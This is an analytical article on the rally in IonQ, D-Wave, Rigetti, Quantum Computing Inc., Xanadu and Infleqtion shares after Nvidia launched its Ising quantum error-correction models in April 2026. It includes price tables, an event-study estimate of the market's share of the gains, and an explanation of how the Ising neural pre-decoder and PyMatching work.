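# The rally in quantum computing shares after Nvidia launched Ising in April 2026

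## The listed quantum companies before April 14, 2026

On April 14, 2026, Nvidia released Ising, a family of open AI models for calibrating quantum processors (adjusting their control settings so that operations stay accurate) and decoding their errors. By the end of that week, shares in IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantum Computing Inc. had risen by roughly 30% to 60%, and shares in Xanadu, which was new to the stock market, had risen far more. All five are pure-play quantum companies, meaning listed companies whose business is almost entirely quantum technology, unlike IBM or Nvidia. Their revenues were small going into April, and shares in the four that had traded through the previous autumn were far below their prices from that time.

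### Quantum computers and their errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 (superposition) and whose states can depend on one another (entanglement). A program changes the qubits step by step through operations called gates, and a final measurement turns the result into an ordinary string of 0s and 1s. The programmer arranges the gates so that this measurement is likely to give the right answer. IonQ's *2025 Annual Report* lists the main hoped-for uses of such machines: simulating molecules and materials, factoring the large numbers on which much encryption relies, and solving hard optimisation problems. In the letter at the front, the chief executive claims an existing commercial advantage over ordinary computers in several areas, but according to the business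 description later in the report, today's quantum computers cannot solve the problems on that list.

Errors are the main reason. Any contact between a qubit and its surroundings, or any flaw in the signals that control it, introduces noise, which accumulates as a program runs. Engineers measure this by gate fidelity, roughly the probability that a gate does what it should. If each gate works with probability *f* and faults occur independently, a program of *n* gates finishes without a fault with probability *f*ⁿ. Rigetti (2026) reported a median fidelity of 99% for two-qubit gates on its 108-qubit machine. At that level, a program of 100 such gates finishes without a fault about 37% of the time. IonQ's record of 99.99% gives about the same probability for 10,000 gates. Each additional nine allows a program about ten times as long, but many of the applications people hope for need millions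 of gates or more, so better hardware alone will probably not be enough to run them.

The usual remedy is error correction, which spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly runs measurements that reveal faults without disturbing the data. A program on an ordinary computer, called the decoder, then infers which errors occurred from these measurements. This requires many extra qubits and a decoder fast enough to keep up with the processor. Xanadu (2026) aims to deliver up to 500 logical qubits in 2029 or 2030, while Rigetti describes fault-tolerant computing, in which errors no longer ruin the result, as a longer-term objective. Anything that promises to bring errors under control sooner is therefore relevant to when these companies might have a large market.

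All of this concerns gate-model machines, which run a chosen sequence of gates and can in principle carry out any quantum algorithm. The user of an annealer instead encodes an optimisation problem, such as which van should carry which parcel, in the interactions between pairs of qubits, so that the arrangement with the lowest energy is the best answer. The machine starts its qubits in a simple state and gradually changes the controls, letting the qubits settle into a candidate answer that is often good but not always the best. The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Reports 179% Revenue Jump in 2025 as Bookings Accelerate* (2026) likewise describes annealers as mainly for optimisation and gate-model systems as for broader algorithms. Noise harms annealers too, but the commercial ones don't use logical qubits or decoders, so progress in decoding matters mostly to the makers of gate-model machines.

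### The six companies

IonQ, of College Park, Maryland, is the largest of the group by revenue. It builds gate-model computers from ions, electrically charged atoms that it holds in a vacuum and controls with lasers or, in newer designs, with electronics. IonQ (2026) reported that revenue tripled in 2025, partly through acquisitions, and that organic growth in the core computing business was nearly 80%. During the year it bought makers of atomic clocks and secure networks, as well as a satellite-imaging company.

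Infleqtion, of Louisville, Colorado, builds gate-model quantum computers that use neutral atoms. It also sells optical clocks, radio receivers and motion sensors, and its customers include NASA and the American and British governments (Infleqtion, 2026).

D-Wave is the annealing company, but it also develops its own gate-model technology. In January 2026 it completed its purchase of Quantum Circuits, a smaller gate-model firm. The machines from that purchase are still very small. MarketBeat (2026) reported 8-qubit systems on offer and a 17-qubit one due later in the year. D-Wave's revenue nearly tripled in 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Revenue Increased 179% Year over Year* (2026), but it was uneven. Sales of whole systems brought in $16.2 million of the year's total, according to Quartr's *D-Wave Quantum (QBTS) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and total revenue in the fourth quarter was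 only $2.8 million.

Rigetti, of Berkeley, California, makes gate-model processors from superconducting circuits, which it fabricates on chips and cools to extremely low temperatures. Rigetti says they run gates about 1,000 times faster than trapped ions. Their fidelities are lower than IonQ's, as the figures above show. Rigetti was the only one of the six companies whose revenue is known to have fallen in 2025, by about a third from $10.8 million in 2024.

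Xanadu, of Toronto, builds gate-model quantum computers that use light, and it leads development of PennyLane, a free software library for programming quantum machines. Its revenue nearly tripled, partly because of one large services contract. The company calls itself the first listed pure-play in photonic quantum computing, but that claim does not account for Quantum Computing Inc., another listed photonic quantum company.

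Quantum Computing Inc. (ticker QUBT) is a single company in Hoboken, New Jersey, with 72 full-time employees at the end of 2025. In its coverage of the April rally, Quartz (2026) shortened the name to "Quantum Computing", which a newcomer could take for the whole industry. The company's *Form 10-K* (2026) cites a count of more than 700 companies in quantum technology, about 400 of them focused on quantum computing, and names IBM, Google and Microsoft among its competitors.

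Quantum Computing Inc. sells photonic devices, which work with light. Its computer, Dirac, sends photons round a loop and uses feedback to steer them towards the pattern that loses the least light, which represents a good solution to an optimisation problem. Dirac is closer in purpose to an annealer than to IonQ's or Rigetti's machines, and it runs at room temperature. The company also offers laser range-finding, vibration sensors and optical chips from a small factory in Arizona. In February 2026 it paid $110 million for Luminar Semiconductor, a maker of lasers and light detectors. Its revenue rose from $373,000 in 2024 to $682,000 in 2025, according to company filings compiled by edgar.tools. IonQ's 2025 revenue was about 190 times as large.

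| Company (ticker) | 2025 revenue | Exchange and start of trading | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ (IONQ) | $130.0 million | New York Stock Exchange, October 2021 | Merger with the shell company dMY Technology Group III |
| Infleqtion (INFQ) | $32.5 million | New York Stock Exchange, February 17, 2026 | Merger with the shell company Churchill Capital Corp X |
| D-Wave (QBTS) | $24.6 million | New York Stock Exchange, August 2022 | Merger with the shell company DPCM Capital |
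| Rigetti (RGTI) | $7.1 million | Nasdaq, March 2022 | Merger with the shell company Supernova Partners II |
| Xanadu (XNDU) | $4.6 million | Nasdaq and Toronto, March 27, 2026 | Merger with the shell company Crane Harbor |
| Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT) | $0.7 million | Nasdaq, July 2021 | Moved up from over-the-counter trading |

Together the six took in just under $200 million in 2025, and IonQ alone accounted for nearly two thirds of it.

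Five of the listed quantum companies went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares to the public and then looks for a private business to merge with. The business takes over the SPAC's listing and whatever cash its investors have left in. For a company with large research bills and few sales, the cash can matter as much as the listing. Xanadu had $16.2 million in the bank at the end of 2025, and its merger three months later brought in $302 million before costs. Infleqtion received more than $550 million from its merger.

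Quantum Computing Inc. was once called Innovative Beverage Group Holdings. It turned to quantum software in 2018 and acquired its photonic hardware only in 2022, by merging with QPhoton. As late as October 2025, AlphaQuery's *Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT)* (2025) still described the company as a developer of application software in Leesburg, Virginia.

All six companies were losing money. IonQ reported the largest net loss for 2025, $510.4 million. D-Wave lost $355.1 million and Rigetti $216.2 million, but warrants accounted for $270.5 million of D-Wave's loss and $150.6 million of Rigetti's. Warrants give their holders the right to buy new shares at a fixed price. They become more valuable when the share price rises, as it did sharply at both companies during 2025, and the company must record the increase as a cost even though it pays no cash.

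The same high share prices let the companies raise large amounts of cash. At the end of 2025, D-Wave held $884.5 million in cash and securities and Rigetti held $589.8 million. IonQ had $3.3 billion, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Surpasses $100 Million in Annual Revenue, Reports Quantum Sales Accelerating*. Quantum Computing Inc., which had the smallest sales, raised over $1.5 billion during the year, enough to cover more than fifteen years of spending at its fourth-quarter rate of $22.1 million a quarter (Quantum Computing Inc., 2026). The companies' shares fell in the following months, but not because investors feared they would soon run out of money.

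### The fall from October 2025 to April 2026

Four stock-market terms are useful for reading the prices:

- Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares.
- The price-to-sales ratio is market capitalisation divided by the last twelve months' revenue.
- Beta is how many percent a share tends to move when the whole market moves one percent.
- Short interest is the number of shares that investors who expect the price to fall have borrowed and sold.

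The shares peaked in October 2025, when IonQ reached a record close of $82.09. By late February 2026 IonQ had fallen 59%, to $33.59. Strong annual results then lifted it almost 22% in a day, to $40.88, according to International Business Times Australia's *IonQ Shares Surge 22% on Explosive Q4 Revenue Beat, Bullish 2026 Guidance*, but that was still only half its October record. These shares had therefore already moved by a fifth in one session before Nvidia's announcement.

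Quantum Computing Inc. fell further. Its shares traded between $6.18 and $25.84 over 52 weeks, according to *QUBT Historical Data* (2026) on Investing.com. They closed at $21.46 on October 13, 2025, and fell to the $6.18 low on March 30, 2026. On April 13, the last trading day before the launch, they closed at $7.27, 72% below the high. In the last quarter of 2025, the company had sold about 37 million new shares to institutional investors for $750 million, or $20.17 a share. By April 13, those investors had lost 64% of their money on paper.

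Much of the decline came after New Year. In early March, Parameter put Quantum Computing Inc. about 18% down for 2026, while the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was up about 0.5%, so a weak stock market does not explain the fall up to that point. For D-Wave and Rigetti, the best indication comes from the week of the launch, when Quartz reported that they were still down roughly 20% and 15% since January, after gains of 50% and more than 20%. Those figures imply that D-Wave had lost nearly half its value between January and the launch, and Rigetti more than a quarter. These estimates are rough because Quartz rounded its figures, but they fit the wider pattern. *Nvidia Ising sends quantum stocks soaring* (Kumar, 2026) describes the group as having spent much of the year under pressure.

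Infleqtion and Xanadu have no October peak for comparison because neither was trading under its own name then. Xanadu had traded for only eleven sessions when Nvidia announced Ising, too few to establish what a normal day for the share looked like.

A share that has lost 72% must gain about 255% to return to its earlier price, so even a very large gain in one week could recover only a small part of the loss. At $7.27 a share on April 13, Quantum Computing Inc.'s 224.5 million shares were worth about $1.6 billion. The company had ended 2025 with $1.5 billion in cash and investments, and had since spent $110 million on Luminar Semiconductor. Investors were thus paying roughly $200 million for everything else it owned: the optimisation machines, the chip factory, the patents and the newly acquired laser business.

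## How far the shares rose, and how much of the rise the market explains

Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT) closed at $7.27 on April 13 and at $9.40 on April 15, a two-day rise of 29.3%. D-Wave gained 42% over the same two sessions and IonQ 45%. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of more than 3,000 shares weighted toward large technology companies, also rose, by 3.6% in those two days and 6.8% over the week of the launch. Some of the quantum companies' gain would therefore probably have come without any news about quantum computing. By a reasonable estimate, the market accounts for about a quarter of QUBT's two-day rise and two fifths of its rise over the week. Both fractions are uncertain because they depend on how strongly QUBT normally follows the market.

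### Prices and volumes from April 10 to April 24

Closing prices are in dollars, with millions of shares traded in brackets. A dash means that no figure is given.

| Date | QUBT | D-Wave | Rigetti | IonQ | Xanadu | Infleqtion | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri, April 10 | 7.06 (7.9) | 14.25 (13.8) | 14.68 (17.3) | – | – | 12.59 | about 22,900 |
| Mon, April 13 | 7.27 (7.2) | 14.65 (16.3) | 15.13 (16.9) | 29.76 | about 8.80 (0.8) | – | 23,183 |
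| Tue, April 14 | 8.11 (23.2) | 16.97 (42.7) | 16.87 (57.0) | 35.77 | – | – | 23,639 |
| Wed, April 15 | 9.40 (43.7) | 20.81 (97.7) | 19.11 (77.2) | 43.25 (85.2) | 25.18 (9.0) | – | 24,016 |
| Thu, April 16 | 9.44 (33.7) | 21.52 (89.4) | 19.45 (62.6) | 44.68 | 32.67 | – | 24,103 |
| Fri, April 17 | 9.57 (22.1) | 21.69 (45.9) | 19.81 (40.4) | 46.09 | 30.20 | – | 24,468 |
| Mon, April 20 | 9.83 (19.7) | 21.66 (39.0) | 19.64 (37.8) | – | – | – | – |
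| Tue, April 21 | 9.41 (18.0) | 20.36 (36.9) | 18.25 (35.9) | 46.28 | 22.90 | – | 24,260 |
| Wed, April 22 | 9.86 (16.3) | 21.24 (33.8) | 18.38 (34.1) | 47.36 (34.7) | – | – | 24,658 |
| Thu, April 23 | 9.05 (18.9) | 19.31 (29.4) | 16.86 (27.6) | 43.63 (36.0) | – | – | 24,439 |
| Fri, April 24 | 8.94 (13.1) | 18.49 (23.7) | 16.61 (19.6) | 42.69 (20.7) | – | – | 24,837 |

The QUBT column comes from *QUBT Historical Data*, D-Wave's from Stoculator's *D-Wave Quantum Inc. (QBTS) NYSE* and Rigetti's from Stock Alarm. Stock Alarm's April 14 figures for Rigetti match those in AJ Bell's *Rigetti Computing (RGTI)*. IonQ's April 13 price is calculated from Barchart (2026), which reported that the shares rose 20.19% to $35.77 on April 14. IonQ's later closes come from daily market reports, AlphaQuery's *IonQ, Inc. (IONQ)* and, from April 22, Twelve Data's *IonQ, Inc*. The single figure for Infleqtion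 comes from Equibles' *Infleqtion, Inc*.

Volume counts are less exact than prices. For D-Wave on April 15, Stoculator gives 97.66 million shares traded, while Batycka's *Quantum Computing Stocks Surge After NVIDIA Ising Launch* gives 90.2 million.

| Company | Two-day rise | Week of the launch | April 17 to April 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xanadu | about 186% | about 286% | −24% (to April 21) |
| IonQ | 45.3% | about 60% | −7.4% |
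| D-Wave | 42.0% | 52.2% | −14.8% |
| QUBT | 29.3% | 35.6% | −6.6% |
| Rigetti | 26.3% | 34.9% | −16.2% |
| Infleqtion | – | about 25% (by Thursday afternoon) | – |
| Nasdaq Composite | 3.6% | 6.8% | +1.5% |

Trading volume was also unusually high. QUBT's rose from 7.16 million shares on April 13 to 43.70 million on April 15, nearly a fifth of the company's outstanding shares. D-Wave's volume also rose about sixfold between those dates. IonQ traded 85.2 million shares on April 15, against a 20-day average of 19.7 million, according to Baselight's *Quantum computing stocks surge in lockstep* (2026).

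QUBT, D-Wave, Rigetti and IonQ all gained more on Wednesday, April 15, than on Tuesday, when Nvidia released Ising. QUBT rose 11.6% on Tuesday and 15.9% on Wednesday, while D-Wave rose 15.8% and then 22.6%. The announcement was public for at least part of Tuesday's session, so if investors had simply revalued the companies when they read it, most of the rise should have come that day. The larger gains on Wednesday fit better with news that took time to spread, brokers' comments that reached the press that day, or buying that attracted more buying.

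In the second week, the Nasdaq rose another 1.5%, while Rigetti lost 16% and D-Wave 15%. By April 24, Rigetti was only 9.8% above its April 13 close, while the Nasdaq was 7.1% above its own. Any beta above about 1.4 would account for all of Rigetti's remaining gain. IonQ was still 43% above its April 13 close.

### Why the published percentages differ

Reports that week put QUBT's gain at more than 20%, at 34% and at 35%, all of which are consistent with the same prices. Measured from the close on Friday, April 10, QUBT was up 21% when trading opened on Wednesday, 33.7% at Thursday's close and 35.6% at Friday's. Quartz gave the lowest figure, reporting gains "exceeding 20%" for QUBT and Rigetti and 50% for IonQ and D-Wave. D-Wave did not reach 50% until Thursday, when QUBT was up at least 27% throughout trading, so the Quartz figure for QUBT is best read as a minimum. Measured from Monday's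 close instead, QUBT's gain for the week was 31.6%.

A fourth figure, 35.2%, comes from the price history on Investing.com and is the gain over the month from March 23 to April 21, when the share price rose from $6.96 to $9.41. It is similar to the gain for the launch week only by chance.

Some data services also leave out overnight price changes. For April 15, Batycka reports a 20.95% rise for IonQ and Baselight reports 12.75%, although both give a close of $43.25. Baselight measured from that morning's opening price, which was already well above Tuesday's close. Measuring from the open also reduces D-Wave's gain from 22.6% to 12.3% and Rigetti's from 13.3% to 6.9%. Twelve Data uses the same method and reports a 3.81% fall for IonQ on April 24, when the fall from the previous close was 2.2%. Close-to-close figures are the right ones here because shareholders also gain or lose from overnight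 moves.

*RGTI, IONQ, QBTS, QUBT, XNDU Stocks Extend 4-Day Rally* (Suresh, 2026) was written on Wednesday, so the first two days of the rally it describes came before the launch. QUBT rose 4.1% and 3.0% on those days, which is ordinary for this share.

The figures for Xanadu's rise differ the most, at 237% and 430%. The lower figure comes from Baselight's *Xanadu Quantum surges 47% on 7.6x volume* (2026), which compared the share's $7.47 close on April 7 with its $25.18 close on April 15. That period starts a week before the launch, and the share had already gained roughly 18% by April 13. Baselight also calls the rise a four-session run, but the period covers six sessions.

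The higher number comes from Benzinga's *Quantum Stocks Are Booming* (2026), published during trading on Thursday, April 16, which puts the gain so far that week at more than 430%. No closing price gives a gain near that size. Xanadu closed at $32.67 on Thursday and $30.20 on Friday, going by the price and daily change on Stock Analysis' *Xanadu Quantum Technologies Limited (XNDU)*. The figure probably reflects a brief peak, most likely on Thursday. The Investing.com page *Xanadu Quantum Technologies Ltd (XNDU)* lists a 52-week high of $42.44 without a date, but Baselight's high as of April 15 was still $28.25, and the share had fallen to $22.90 by April 21, according to AlphaQuery's *Xanadu Quantum Technologies Limited (XNDU)*. A 430% gain ending at or below $42.44 must have started from about $8 or less, which fits Xanadu's Monday opening price of $7.82.

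Anyone who bought at $42.44 on Thursday had lost 23% by the close. The 430% gain lasted only a few minutes or hours, so it is a poor description of the week.

The best estimate of Xanadu's rise in the week of the launch is about 286%, using Monday's opening price in place of Friday's close. Its two-day rise was 186% if measured from the $8.80 on Robinhood's *Xanadu Quantum*, but that may be a price from during the session. Monday's prices ranged from $7.66 to $9.39, so the two-day rise was between 168% and 229%. On either measure, Xanadu rose several times as much as any of the others.

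### A record week for the whole market

The United States was at war with Iran that spring, and share prices rose and fell with the prospects for peace and for the flow of oil from the Persian Gulf. In late March the S&P 500 stood nearly 10% below its January record. It then rose more than 10% in about two weeks and set a new record on April 15, according to the Associated Press report *Wall Street hits record as S&P 500 continues 2-week rally* (PBS, 2026). That day regional officials described an "in principle agreement" to extend a ceasefire.

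Over the weekend before the launch, talks between the United States and Iran ended without a deal, and President Trump announced a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The Nasdaq still rose 1.2% on Monday, its ninth daily gain in a row, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Secures Longest Win Streak Since 2023*. By Friday it had risen for 13 sessions in a row, the longest streak since 1992, and both it and the S&P 500 had set records three days in a row. Financial News' *U.S. Stocks Hit Record Highs for a Third Straight Day* (2026) attributes Friday's gains to Trump's remark that an agreement with Iran could come within a day or two. The VIX, which measures the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices, had fallen to 17.48 from as high as 31.65 on March 27.

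Investors were especially keen on technology shares that had done badly earlier in the year. Oracle rose 12.7% on Monday, the day before the launch, and another 4.2% on Wednesday. ServiceNow gained 7.3% on Wednesday. Both had fallen on worries about artificial intelligence and were still well down for the year. The oddest case was Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose 582% in a day after it announced that it was moving into computing infrastructure for AI and changing its name to NewBird AI. Quantum computing shares fitted this mood well because they were technology shares that had fallen a long way and now had a connection to AI.

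### Taking out the market's part

The standard tool for separating a piece of news from the general market is the event study. It starts from a period before the news and measures how the share usually moved with the market. It then calculates the return this relationship would predict for the days around the news, and subtracts that from the actual return. What is left is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

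Beta is the share's usual sensitivity to the market, and alpha is its average return on days when the market is flat. Both must be estimated from data that end before the event, because otherwise the jump being studied would inflate the beta used to explain it.

This example uses a round beta of 3 and an alpha of zero. The Nasdaq rose 3.6% over the two days, so the formula predicts a rise of 10.8% for QUBT. QUBT actually rose 29.3%, which leaves an abnormal return of 18.5 percentage points. Over the week of the launch, the Nasdaq rose 6.84%, so the predicted rise is 20.5%. QUBT rose 35.6%, which leaves 15.0 points. The abnormal return is smaller over the week, even though QUBT gained more, because the Nasdaq also rose over the other three days (Monday, Thursday and Friday) and QUBT did not rise three times as much.

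Pairing QUBT's daily returns with the Nasdaq's gives an estimate of the stock's actual beta. Official index closes from the Federal Reserve's economic database (FRED) provide ten such pairs, for December 9 to 12, 2025, and March 26 to April 2, 2026. The December closes are from FRED's *NASDAQ Composite Index (NASDAQCOM)*, and the late March closes are from FRED's *NASDAQ Composite (NASDAQCOM)*. FRED is also the source for April 1 and 2.

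| Date | Nasdaq Composite | QUBT |
|---|---|---|
| December 9 | +0.1% | +1.5% |
| December 10 | +0.3% | −4.9% |
| December 11 | −0.3% | +2.1% |
| December 12 | −1.7% | −6.1% |
| March 26 | −2.4% | −2.7% |
| March 27 | −2.1% | −6.5% |
| March 30 | −0.7% | −5.3% |
| March 31 | +3.8% | +8.6% |
| April 1 | +1.2% | −3.1% |
| April 2 | +0.2% | +3.5% |

The straight line that best fits these ten points has a slope of 2.04, which is the estimated beta. Ten days is very few; event studies commonly use a hundred or more. The standard error is 0.65, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5. Leaving out a single day, March 31, lowers the estimate to 1.4. The fitted alpha is about −1% a day, with a slightly larger standard error, so there is no good evidence that it differs from zero. Including it would add two percentage points to the two-day abnormal return and nearly five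 to the week's, so leaving it out is more cautious.

| Beta used for QUBT | Two-day rise the market predicts | Two-day abnormal return | Week's rise the market predicts | Week's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 (estimated) | 7.3% | 22.0 points | 14.0% | 21.6 points |
| 3 (illustrative) | 10.8% | 18.5 points | 20.5% | 15.0 points |
| 3.75 (published) | 13.5% | 15.8 points | 25.7% | 9.9 points |

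The highest beta in the table, 3.75, comes from a later company snapshot on Google. The period it covers includes the April rally, an overlap that event studies are designed to avoid. Published betas are also usually calculated from several years of returns, and QUBT was a different sort of company for much of that time. The figure is still useful as an upper case. With a beta of 3.75, the market would explain less than half of the two-day rise but over 70% of the week's.

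The market's rally began two weeks before Ising, which allows another check that does not depend on ten scattered days. From March 30 to April 13, when hopes of peace were lifting prices and Nvidia had not yet announced anything, the Nasdaq rose 11.5%, QUBT 15.2%, D-Wave 12.9% and Rigetti 17.3%. With a beta of 3, QUBT should have gained about 34%. Over the next two sessions, the Nasdaq rose less than a third as much as it had in those two weeks, but the same three companies gained between 26% and 42%. This comparison is probably the best single piece of evidence that something beyond the general market moved the shares on April 14 and 15. It also suggests that a beta of 3 overstates the market's effect.

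The unexplained part is larger for IonQ and D-Wave. Google listed IonQ's beta as 2.81 in late April, and Stock Analysis' *D-Wave Quantum Inc. (QBTS)* listed D-Wave's as 1.94 in May. Those betas leave about 35 percentage points of each company's two-day rise unexplained. Both again cover a period that includes the rally, but the market moved so little over the two days that even a beta of 5 would leave 27 points of IonQ's rise and 24 of D-Wave's unexplained.

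The method compares a share with the market as a whole, but some kinds of share did much better than the market that week for reasons of their own. Better data on beta would not fix this. Oracle's 12.7% gain on Monday would also show up as a large abnormal return. If investors were buying battered technology shares in general, part of QUBT's 22 points came from that rather than from Ising. An index of similar companies outside quantum computing would be a better comparison and would probably leave a smaller remainder.

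### QUBT's ordinary swings

Whether 22 points is a lot depends on how much the share normally moves. Stock Alarm's *Quantum Computing, Inc* lists daily prices from November 5, 2025 to February 3, 2026, which give 60 daily returns. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary around their average, is 6.0%. IonQ is about as volatile. AlphaQuery's annualised figure of 94% is equivalent to 5.9% a day, though it covers a period that includes the rally.

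If daily moves are independent, the standard deviation of returns grows with the square root of the number of days. For QUBT, it is 8.5% over two days and 13.4% over five. The two-day abnormal return of 22.0 points is therefore 2.6 standard deviations, which is unusual. The week's abnormal return of 21.6 points is only 1.6 standard deviations, and with a beta of 3 it falls to 1.1, well within the share's normal weekly range. The three weeks before the launch were calmer, with a daily standard deviation of 4.2%. Measured against that period, the abnormal returns rise to 3.7 standard deviations for the two days and 2.3 for the week.

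These ratios don't give exact odds, because large moves in shares like QUBT are much more common than a bell curve implies. The actual moves in those 60 days are more informative. QUBT moved by more than 10% on four of the days. Its largest two-day gain was 23.5%, on December 3 and 4, and no other reached 20%. April's two-day gain of 29.3% was larger, but not by a wide margin. Tuesday's 11.6% gain was smaller than three of that winter's daily gains, and Wednesday's 15.9% was larger than any of them.

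QUBT's trading volume on April 15 also stands out mostly because the weeks before had been so quiet. The 43.7 million shares traded that day were six times Monday's number, but 71.4 million had traded on November 17 and 64.7 million the day after, at higher prices.

### Other news that week

An event study measures the abnormal return on a date, but it can't be used to separate the effects of announcements made that day, and April 14 had several. It is World Quantum Day, an informal occasion that scientists have used since 2021 to publicise the field. They chose the date because 4.14 matches the opening digits of the Planck constant, a basic number in quantum physics, in one common set of units. Quartz says that Nvidia picked the date on purpose. Other companies also have a reason to hold announcements for that day, and journalists have a reason to write about quantum computing, so other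 quantum news was likely to coincide with Nvidia's launch.

IonQ had the most news of its own. On Tuesday it confirmed a contract under Heterogeneous Architectures for Quantum, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. It also announced that it had used light to link two separate trapped-ion systems. Such links could let a company build a large computer out of several small ones. Batycka credits both announcements with adding to IonQ's gains.

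The price data allow a rough limit on how much the contract and the link added to IonQ's rise. On Tuesday IonQ rose 20.2%, while D-Wave, QUBT and Rigetti rose between 11.5% and 15.8%. If the four companies would otherwise have moved alike, IonQ's own news added roughly 4 to 9 percentage points that day. On Wednesday D-Wave rose slightly more than IonQ. The contract and the link may have added less than Tuesday's 4 to 9 points, because IonQ was also among the companies already using Ising, which may have helped lift its shares.

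Suresh lists a second reason for Rigetti's rise on April 15, which is that the company had put its 108-qubit system, Cepheus-1-108Q, on the market the week before. This is doubtful because investors showed little interest in the machine when it was new. Rigetti gained 3.5% between April 2 and April 10, less than the Nasdaq's gain of about 4.7%. It then had the smallest two-day rise of the companies with a full set of prices.

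A market report on Webull about trading on April 16 mentions both Nvidia's models and remarks by D-Wave's chief executive at the Semafor World Economy conference, but D-Wave had made nearly all of its gain by the previous evening. Benzinga also cites industry-wide news, an S&P Global report on growing investment in quantum technology.

Xanadu's rise is the hardest to interpret. Baselight attributes it to Nvidia's tools and the company's part in a DARPA quantum initiative, but Xanadu's recent listing probably matters more to the size of the rise. Fewer than 800,000 of its shares, worth about $7 million, changed hands on April 13. When so few shares normally trade, a modest number of eager buyers can push the price up a long way. Xanadu's trading history was also too short to give a usable beta.

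None of these reports gives any company news for QUBT, which gained 29% in two days. Of the five shares that rose most, it is the clearest example of a rise without company news. The gain must have come from the market, from news about the sector, or from buyers treating all quantum shares as one group.

### Six shares on one date

Shares in all six companies rose that week, but they nearly always move together, so once one had jumped, a jump in the others added very little evidence that Ising was the cause. Over the 15 sessions before the launch, from March 23 to April 13, the correlation between daily returns was 0.94 for QUBT and Rigetti, 0.90 for D-Wave and Rigetti, and 0.88 for D-Wave and QUBT, where 1 would mean perfectly matched movements.

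Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations. If *n* shares are equally volatile and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent shares. With six shares and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 6 / 5.5, or about 1.1. Part of that correlation comes from the general market, which the event study removes. If taking it out lowered the correlation to 0.7, the six would still count for only 1.3.

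Averaging the six companies' abnormal returns would not make the case for Ising much stronger. Anything else that moved quantum shares on April 14 and 15, whether World Quantum Day, the S&P Global report or sudden demand for technology shares that had fallen sharply, would have affected all six companies at once, so averaging would not remove it. A statistical test that treated the returns as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of more than two, and so greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

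## What Nvidia released and which companies could use it

Ising consists of Ising Decoding, which helps a decoder work out faster which errors have occurred, and Ising Calibration, which reads the plots engineers use to tune a quantum processor. In the launch announcement, Nvidia (2026) claimed that the decoding models are up to 2.5 times faster and 3 times more accurate than PyMatching, a widely used open-source decoder, and that the calibration model cuts tuning time from days to hours. Nvidia's simulations support the decoding figures, but only for error-correction codes far too large for Rigetti's 108-qubit machine. Among the six listed companies, shares in those with the most to gain from Ising mostly did not rise the most.

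### How Ising Decoding works

*Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and Nvidia's tests of it. The paper uses the surface code, a common error-correcting scheme that arranges qubits on a square grid. A surface code of distance *d* stores one logical qubit in *d*² data qubits and uses another *d*² − 1 qubits for checks. At least *d* separate errors must occur to corrupt the logical qubit without triggering a check. Larger codes are therefore safer if the hardware's error rate is below a threshold of about 0.7%. A distance-13 code takes 337 physical qubits and a distance-31 code takes 1,921.

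Decoding then has four steps:

1. The processor measures every check again and again. Each full set of measurements is a round. Wherever a result differs from the previous round, the software records a warning. An error on a data qubit usually produces two warnings side by side in one round, while a faulty measurement produces two warnings at the same check in successive rounds.
2. The software stacks the rounds into a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for the grid and one for time. A 3D convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every point in the block, looks at the warnings around each point and estimates which data qubits and which measurements went wrong.
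3. The software applies these corrections and recalculates the warnings. Most of them disappear, because most errors are isolated. The network can't reliably fix a chain of errors that is longer than its field of view, which is 9 grid steps in the Fast model and 13 in the Accurate one.
4. PyMatching takes the remaining warnings and pairs them up in the way that requires the likeliest set of errors. The software combines its corrections with the network's to get the final answer.

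According to Chamberland and colleagues, the time PyMatching's kind of matching takes can grow with the cube of the density of warnings, whereas the network takes the same time however many there are. At distance 21 and an error rate of 0.6%, PyMatching alone took 29.95 microseconds per round. The smallest network took 1.87 microseconds to remove most of the warnings, and PyMatching then took 11.30. The total was 13.17 microseconds, which made decoding 2.27 times faster. The network saves less time when errors are rare, because PyMatching is already quick.

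The decoder has to be fast because the error checks run continuously. Superconducting processors complete a round of checks about every microsecond, according to *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Jin, Yelin and Gu, 2026). Suppose the decoder needs two microseconds per round, and after 1,000 rounds the program reaches a gate that depends on the decoder's result. Decoding that block takes 2,000 microseconds, during which the processor produces 2,000 more rounds. Those take 4,000 microseconds to decode at the next such gate, and the wait keeps doubling, to more than 17 minutes by the twentieth gate. Sharing the blocks among several decoders prevents this backlog, but the program still has to wait for each block to be decoded.

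### Where "2.5x faster" and "3x more accurate" come from

Chamberland and colleagues simulated all the errors and used no data from quantum hardware. In their noise model, each two-qubit gate fails with a set probability, and idle qubits and measurements fail at similar rates. They timed the network on one GB300, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and PyMatching on an Nvidia Grace processor. They left out the time needed to transfer data between the two processors, which they estimated to be negligible.

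The table gives results for the two networks that are the same size as the released Fast and Accurate models. Each figure compares the network plus PyMatching with uncorrelated PyMatching alone, so a figure below 1 means that adding the network made performance worse. An asterisk marks an extrapolated figure.

| Distance and error rate | Fast: speed | Fast: accuracy | Accurate: speed | Accurate: accuracy |
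|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 13, 0.6% | 1.83 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.76 |
| 21, 0.3% | 1.88 | 0.70 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 21, 0.6% | 2.27 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| 31, 0.3% | 1.98 | 1.37* | 1.97 | 3.02* |
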